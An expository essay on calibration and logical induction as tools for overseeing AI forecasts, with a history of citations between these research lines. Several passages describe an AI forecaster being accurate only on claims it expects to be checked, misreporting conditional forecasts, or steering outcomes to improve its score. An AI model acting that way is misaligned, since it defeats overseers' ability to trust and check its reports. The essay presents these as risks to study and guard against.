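An AI system may make claims that take people months to check. In logical induction, the average error on such claims goes to zero if the test waits for each result before it counts the next case. This guarantee covers only claims that someone eventually settles, so a system that could recognise those claims might be accurate on them and inaccurate on the rest.

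An overseer can counter this by randomly choosing which claims to check after the system has stated its probabilities. If people check 100 of 10,000 claims, the average error on those 100 will typically be within 0.1 of the average on all 10,000. This is ordinary sampling and doesn't need logical induction. It also helps little with rare kinds of claims. If a kind makes up 1% of the total, people would check only about one claim of that kind.

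Prover-estimator debate is for cases where a person can check small parts of an argument. If nobody can check a claim at all, the overseer can still test whether the system's probabilities are consistent with each other. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it allows no Dutch book, a set of bets that profits whatever happens. Traders in logical induction look for such bets, and in several recent papers researchers look for them in language models' answers.

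Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on stock returns, with 365,100 elicitations in all. In the basic version, a model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range or combination of ranges. The four ranges produced 14 such events, and the researchers asked each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee with total stakes of 1. This profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence, because it equals the smallest margin within which all of them could be adjusted to become coherent.

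In one case, a model gave a probability of 40.00% to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 38.33% to a rise of less than one, and 81.67% to the return landing in either range. The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33%, so a bettor who buys a third of a share in each of the two ranges and sells a third of a share in the combined range is certain to profit by about 0.011.

The most coherent model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.002 against it, and a profit of at least 0.01 on six of the 100 combinations of stock and day. The average guaranteed profit against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, was 0.199. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

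Coherence depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked their questions. It got worse when they added a news headline about the company or told the model to start from the frequencies in the past returns, and irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. Answers were also less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days. A model that does well on simple checks may therefore do worse on the complicated sets of related claims that overseers most need help with.

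A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. So the case for using coherence tests on unchecked claims depends on the correlation between coherence and accuracy on questions that people can check.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give a reason to doubt that this correlation would survive training. They applied ten kinds of check to 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One check was whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Results on some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with forecasting accuracy, while results on others were of little use in predicting it.

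Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they no longer allow a profit. It did better on the checks it adjusted for but not on others, and its forecasts did not become more accurate. This is what we would expect if the objection about fixed tests is right. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, when we can test whether forecasters that are more consistent today are also more accurate over several years.

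Two later papers extend the approach. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books across different descriptions of the same event, chains of six nested events, and pairs of an event and its complement. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes bounded Dutch books as a training objective for language models. If developers adopt such an objective, they will need to keep some checks out of training, because Paleka and colleagues' forecaster improved only on the checks it was built to pass.

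### Trusting a later or stronger version

A system may have to decide whether to rely on the conclusions it will reach after more thought. If its probabilities today differ from the ones it expects to hold later, a bettor can profit. Suppose the system prices a share in a sentence at 0.30 today but expects, on average, to price it at 0.60 tomorrow. The bettor buys the share from the system for 0.30 and sells the system, for 0.60, a contract that pays tomorrow's price. The next day he sells the share back at that price and uses the money to settle the contract. He keeps 0.30, whatever the new price is and whether or not the sentence is true.

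*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much a bettor can win in this way if the system's losses cannot exceed its wealth. If D is the distance between the current and the expected later probabilities, the largest certain loss is D/(1 + D) of the initial wealth. In the example D is 0.3, so the system can lose 23%. The loss shows that the two valuations conflict, but not which, if either, is accurate.

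For logical inductors, this gap goes to zero, as described earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version for values. It covers the cases in which a logical inductor will later value some bundle of goods at more than 0.70. The inductor's current expected value for the bundle in those cases is close to its current expectation of that later valuation. The self-trust theorem follows from this.

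These theorems concern one market, whose later prices come from the same program after more computation and more proofs. A larger or retrained model is a different program, and logical induction has no theorem about when the old model should trust the new one. Calibrated prediction offers a condition that developers could test, which is that outcomes average q on the occasions when the old model forecasts p and the new one forecasts q. If this holds, using q instead of p on those occasions lowers the average squared error, as in the agreement protocols.

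This much is simple arithmetic, and the developers can estimate the errors from a finite record if the list of weightings is finite. It is a conjecture that a new model that passes on checkable questions also deserves trust on questions that the old model and its overseers cannot check. Rare cases are also a problem. If the two models disagree sharply on fewer than 1% of questions, an overall error bound of 0.01 after 10,000 forecasts gives no guarantee for those questions, which are the ones where it matters which model to believe.

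The condition also covers only accuracy. A new model can be perfectly calibrated and still use its knowledge for purposes its developers would reject, so passing the test is a reason to believe its forecasts but not to let it act on them unsupervised.

### Forecasts that influence what they predict

Once people or machines act on a forecast, the forecast can change the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because an authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that affected what it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts his argument and the reply to it. In the 1950s, Franco Modigliani and others replied that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, some forecast equals the outcome it causes. They relied on fixed-point theorems, as the construction of logical inductors later did.

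If the tests are continuous, defensive forecasting works even when the outcome does not respond continuously to the forecast. Its error bounds hold even if an adversary chooses every outcome after hearing the forecast. This fully answers the objection in a narrow sense, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) confirms that a forecaster who influences outcomes can always efficiently find multicalibrated or outcome-indistinguishable predictions.

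But these predictions may be useless or harmful. Suppose depositors react to a forecast so strongly that a bank fails with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Then a forecaster who always says 0% is calibrated, and so is one who always says 50% or 100%. The one who says 50% explains none of the variation in the outcomes, the kind of poor result the 2025 paper warns about. The one who says 100% predicts every outcome correctly but causes every bank to fail. No test based on the difference between outcome and forecast can distinguish these three forecasters.

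*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several ways an AI system might come to exploit this freedom without anyone intending it. A model might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep selecting the models with the best records. A model trained only on historical data could also start to steer events after release, when its predictions can affect them for the first time.

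One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which the authorities act and prevent a Covid-19 outbreak if the forecast is above 50%. If the forecast is lower, they do nothing and an outbreak follows. No single probability is correct in this case, which is nearly the same as Dawid's counter-example. The forecaster can instead say that an outbreak is certain if the authorities do nothing and impossible if they act. Both forecasts are correct, and the authorities can use them to decide what to do.

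A forecaster can also abuse this method by misreporting some of its conditional forecasts to influence which action people take. Nobody can check the forecast for an action that nobody took, so a calibration test would not detect the misreporting. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so that they do not benefit from steering the outcome.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) instead uses a predictor whose simulated outcomes may depend on the decision. Its version of outcome indistinguishability requires that, for each decision rule in a given class, the expected loss on simulated outcomes be close to the loss on the real outcomes that the rule would bring about. A bank regulator with such a predictor could compare the results of announcing 0% and 100% before announcing either. The regulator would have to supply the loss function,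 because calibration gives no reason to prefer that the bank survive.

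## Who cited whom, and why contact stayed weak

If a market trades only on one bit per day, and each bit becomes known before the next, a logical inductor and a defensive forecaster play the same game. Vovk and colleagues presented that game at a workshop on artificial intelligence and statistics in January 2005. *Logical Induction* came out eleven years later, and its survey of earlier work does not mention them, even in the 2020 revision.

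### What *Logical Induction* cites

Garrabrant and colleagues name more than 80 people in their survey, from philosophers who study impossible suppositions to computer scientists who combine many learning algorithms into one. They do not name Dawid, Foster, Vohra, Sandroni, Shafer or Vovk.

The closest precedent "Logical Induction" gives for treating beliefs as market prices is a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used a prediction market to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language. Their wording suggests similarity more than influence. They call Dutch book arguments a key inspiration and say that Solomonoff's theory and an essay by Scott Aaronson on computational complexity also inspired them, but they say only that their method closely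 resembles that of the 2012 paper.

The survey also lists 17 properties that a good reasoner might have and traces most of them to earlier authors. For approximate coherence, it cites a 1950 proposal by I. J. Good, a 1967 alternative by Hacking and a third from 2016. Calibration is fifth on the list, but its history is a single sentence that traces the idea to Pascal and perhaps further back. The entry omits everything mathematicians had proved about calibration since 1982.

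The 2017 conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, cites no source for calibration. Its survey also leaves out the 2012 market paper, but adds a paragraph on how epistemic logicians model changes of belief, a field the authors say they neglect in the long version. The conference was about rationality and knowledge, so they may have adapted the survey to that audience.

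One mathematician, Leonid Levin, connects the two theories, which draw on different parts of his work. For their account of ideal prediction, Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by Alexander Zvonkin and Levin on a predictor that does at least as well as every computable one, up to a constant. Vovk credits a 1976 footnote by Levin as the origin of choosing a forecast to suit the test.

### Citations between the theories

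Kosoy's paper on incomplete models is the clearest formal link between logical induction and defensive forecasting. The current version has nine references, including the 2017 conference paper on logical induction and the 2005 paper on defensive forecasting. Kosoy takes the market construction from logical induction and notes that others had studied similar ideas under the name of defensive forecasting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported this work, so at least one researcher close to the group that wrote *Logical Induction* knew of the connection.

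The table lists this link together with others that earlier comparisons have mentioned:

| Year | Citing work | Earlier work | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Vovk and colleagues | Dawid | The counter-example that continuous tests avoid |
| 2016 | Garrabrant and colleagues | Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock | Beliefs as market prices |
| 2017 | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan | An earlier form of the audit-and-correct algorithm |
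| 2017 | Kosoy, on incomplete models | Garrabrant and colleagues | The market construction |
| 2017 | Kosoy, on incomplete models | Vovk and colleagues | Similar ideas |
| 2020 | Dwork, Kim and colleagues | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | Multicalibration as one level of indistinguishability |
| 2024 | Christiano, Hilton and colleagues | Fairness research | The term "multiaccuracy" |
| 2024 | Collina and colleagues | Aaronson | An agreement theorem that theirs generalises |
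| 2024 | Dwork, Hays and colleagues | Vovk | The K29* algorithm |
| 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Dwork, Kim and colleagues | The condition that the estimator has to meet |
| 2025 | Perdomo and Recht | Vovk and colleagues | The whole method |

Logical induction appears in only two rows, and only Kosoy's paper connects it to any of the other theories. The weak contact is specific to logical induction, since alignment researchers did borrow from theoretical computer science in 2024 and 2025 for work on heuristic estimators and debate. Paul Christiano's work shows how close these lines of research were. Garrabrant and colleagues cite his 2014 proposal for relaxing coherence, and ten years later he co-authored the paper that took "multiaccuracy" from fairness research.

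### What the table cannot show

If a pair is missing from the table, one work may still cite the other in a different version, since authors sometimes add a reference when a reader points out a precursor. The works in the table were also chosen because they matter to the theory of calibrated prediction, so they are not a random sample of the literature. A single survey by someone outside these groups could cite all of them.

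The table provides almost no information about citations in the opposite direction. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's 2005 paper predates the 2016 logical induction paper, so it could not have cited it. To find out whether researchers in game-theoretic probability later noticed logical induction, one would have to check works such as Shafer and Vovk's 2019 book or Vovk's *The Diachronic Bayesian*.

A citation also does not show how much one work owes to another. Dwork, Hays and colleagues build their algorithm on Vovk's, while Kosoy mentions defensive forecasting as related work, but each link takes up one row in the table. Authors may also have known of work they did not cite. Garrabrant and colleagues call their survey a small sample and say that the full history is too long for them to do it justice.

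### The forum evidence

In June 2021 Mark Xu published an introductory guide to logical induction on the forum LessWrong, where many alignment researchers discuss their work. The guide calls the theory "Garrabrant induction" and contrasts it with Solomonoff's uncomputable method.

One commenter thought this contrast misleading because computability does not separate the two methods. Solomonoff's becomes computable if the complexity of the programs is limited, and Garrabrant's becomes uncomputable if the limit on the traders is removed. The same commenter added that the guide should mention defensive forecasting as a historical precursor. The dates confirm that defensive forecasting came first, but the commenter did not claim that Garrabrant and colleagues had read the earlier work.

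A second comment, from about the end of 2025, does suggest an influence. Its writer, who was then revising a paper on universal prediction called *Value under Ignorance*, describes "Vovk's trick", gives a paper by Alexey Chernov and Vovk on expert advice as the usual reference, and believes it influenced logical induction.

The trick lets an expert abstain. Suppose a forecaster averages the probabilities of several experts, giving more weight to those with better records. After each outcome, the forecaster multiplies an expert's weight by

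(probability the expert gave to what happened) / (probability the average gave to it).

If the average forecast was 60% and an expert said 80%, the expert's weight is multiplied by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, if the event happens and by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, if it does not. An expert with no opinion can repeat the average of the other experts. This leaves the average unchanged, so the expert has no effect on the forecast. Both ratios are then 1, so the expert's weight also stays the same whether or not the event happens.

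In a betting market, a trader that makes no trade keeps its capital, just as the expert who repeats the average keeps its weight. A trader that starts with a capital of 1 and spends half of it on shares at 0.60 gets about 0.83 shares. It ends up with about 1.33 if the event happens and 0.5 if it does not, the same as the weight of the expert who said 80%.

The likeness is real, but it is weak evidence of influence, and independent rediscovery fits the record at least as well. The same arithmetic holds in any market where bettors stake a fraction of their capital, so Garrabrant and colleagues could have arrived at it from Dutch books or from the 2012 market paper. Experts who abstain were not new either. Kosoy cites a 1997 paper by Yoav Freund and colleagues on combining predictors that specialise. The comment states a belief, without a source, nine years after the event, and Garrabrant and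 colleagues do not include Chernov and Vovk in their own list of inspirations.

### Different problems

No author has said why they did not cite a particular work, so every explanation is partly inference. The best-supported explanation is that the researchers were solving different problems.

The survey in *Logical Induction* follows work in philosophy and logic on how to assign probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted. It discusses the proposals of Good, Savage, Hacking and Haim Gaifman one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues say they designed their algorithm to meet only two of the 17 properties: that a program can compute the probabilities, and that no efficient trader can exploit them. Calibration followed as one theorem among many, so they had less reason to study its history than someone whose main aim was to achieve it.

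A researcher at the same institute drew the line between the two problems in the same year. In the paper on optimal estimators, Kosoy compares three claims:

- The number 7614829 is prime.
- There are no odd perfect numbers (a perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, like 6 = 1 + 2 + 3).
- No infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

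A bet on the first claim has a deadline, because a direct test takes a known amount of time. A bet on the second may stay open indefinitely, because an odd perfect number might turn up after any length of time, and if none exists, nobody can check all the odd numbers. The usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the third claim. Kosoy thought it much less clear that the second and third claims have meaningful probabilities, and so developed a theory for questions drawn from a distribution instead.

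Researchers who forecast weather, loan defaults or patients' survival work on questions like the first claim. They learn every answer, usually by a known date, so they have little use for a theory whose main addition is a way to value bets that may never pay out. A method that needs yesterday's outcome to correct today's forecast doesn't help someone who wants a probability for the second claim.

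Kosoy's next paper offers something like a test of this explanation. The first difference from logical induction that Kosoy lists is the move from logic to sequences of observations. One of the paper's motivating examples, the stream in which every second bit copies the one before it, comes from Marcus Hutter's list of open problems in universal induction. Now that the problem was to forecast a sequence, Kosoy cited defensive forecasting. This is a single case, and Kosoy may have found the 2005 paper for some other reason, but it is what we would expect if researchers mostly find the literature on the problem they are trying to solve.

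### Limits against rates

Theorists who study online forecasting and multicalibration usually state their results as bounds on the error after T days or n samples. They may have made little use of logical induction because its theorems hold only in the limit and so cannot be compared with these bounds.

At least one reader with a background in statistical learning rejected the theory for this reason. The reader drew an analogy with two ways of finding where a function equals zero: Newton's method, which uses the function's slope to improve each guess, and trying all fractions in an arbitrary order. For a well-behaved function, both get as close to the answer as one likes, but nobody would use the second. The reader also imagined changing the program that computes the prices so that it stops adding traders after some unimaginably large number. No user would notice a difference, yet the program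 would no longer be a logical inductor. On this view, the criterion does not describe what makes a program useful.

Kosoy replied in the same discussion that a program with a cut-off still withstands every trader it includes, and that one could list the simplest traders first so that the most important patterns come early. Kosoy also gave a bound on each trader's profit that depends on the trader's starting weight, much like the bound that follows from the market's construction. The reader accepted that the construction might lead to practical algorithms, but did not think the limit theorems made this any more likely.

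Kosoy's other reply weakens the explanation. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the forecasts of two Bayesians eventually merge under certain conditions. Their paper has no convergence rates either, yet Kosoy pointed out that it had more than 500 citations. Dawid's 1982 theorem and the theorem about many checking rules are also limit results, and they became standard references in the theory of calibration. A lack of rates may explain why researchers did not use logical induction in their proofs, but it is a less convincing reason for not mentioning it, and it does not explain why Garrabrant and colleagues omitted defensive forecasting.

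### Vocabulary, venues and timing

The theories use different words for similar things. Kosoy had to include a short translation, in which the market of logical induction becomes a forecaster and its traders become gamblers. Someone who searched for work on markets and logical sentences could easily miss a paper about sceptics and forecasts. But different vocabulary cannot explain the missing citations to work on calibration, because Garrabrant and colleagues use that word in the same sense as Dawid and as Foster and Vohra. Some of Garrabrant's group also knew the language of online learning, since they wrote about it in the 2016 paper on delayed feedback.

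Each side had access to the other's work. Vovk and colleagues put a free preprint online on 30 May 2005 and filed it under machine learning, a field that Garrabrant and colleagues cite extensively. Theoretical computer scientists could have heard about logical induction early, because the complexity theorist Aaronson wrote about it on his blog shortly after it came out. In *Stuff That's Happened*, he called the work a major paper of 130 pages and said that it addressed a question his readers had often raised in the comments. Aaronson's own work influenced both sides, since Garrabrant and colleagues credit his essay and Collina and colleagues generalise his agreement theorem.

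Its length may have put some of these readers off, though this is a guess, and no reader in the record gives length as a reason. The conference version is much shorter but leaves the full proofs to the long paper. A theorist who wanted to know how the market works would have had to read the long version, which spends many pages on logic before it reaches the construction.

Garrabrant and colleagues could not have cited multicalibration in 2016, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it a year later. They could have added it to the 2020 revision, but authors who revise a preprint rarely rewrite the survey of related work. Outcome indistinguishability appeared only in 2020. Timing does not explain why the 2016 paper omitted defensive forecasting, then 11 years old, or Dawid's paper, then 34.

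Contact may also have stayed weak partly because defensive forecasting was less well known than its age suggests, which has little to do with logical induction. Dwork, Hays and colleagues built on Vovk's algorithm 19 years after the first paper on defensive forecasting. In October 2025 Perdomo and Recht still saw a need for an elementary introduction to the method, and they called their tutorial a defence of it. If computer scientists who work on online prediction needed an introduction in 2025, it is not surprising that a group working on logic overlooked the method in 2016.

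### Motives and unpublished work

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted to protect groups of people from inaccurate scores, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was trying to understand how highly capable AI systems might reason. Researchers with such different aims attend different conferences and write for different readers, so one might expect them to miss each other's work.

The institute may also have seen its role as working on what others neglected, which would have given it less reason to search academic journals for solutions. In *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, TsviBT, whose user name matches the name of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, lists three main contributions of the institute. The first is research on highly capable, aligned AI that academia and industry would not produce by default. But the second is steering academia and industry towards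 work on aligned AI, which requires contact with both. *Logical Induction* also surveys the academic literature at length, although it misses this part of it.

Alignment researchers have since borrowed multiaccuracy and outcome indistinguishability, despite the difference in motives. Each idea helped with a problem they already had. Researchers in fairness or online forecasting have not yet had a comparable reason to use logical induction.

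In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to research that it did not publish. This change came too late to explain the omissions of 2016 and 2017. It may have reduced later contact, because outsiders are more likely to take up a theory whose authors keep publishing on it. But nothing in the record shows that the institute withheld a paper on calibration or defensive forecasting.

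Some later results on logical induction remained unpublished, and in one case the reason is known. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are not themselves a logical inductor, because some trader could exploit a market that used them from the first day. When a reader of the 2021 guide called this troubling, another commenter described a relaxed criterion that allows prices to stay fixed, and credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the work on the proof. The commenter recalled that relaxing the criterion makes little difference in the end, because any method that meets the relaxed version for every deductive process also meets the original one.

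Another reader asked for a written version. The commenter agreed there should be one but had many other things to write up, and it still did not exist when someone asked again later. A mathematician who wanted to build on this result would have no proof to check and could cite only a forum thread.
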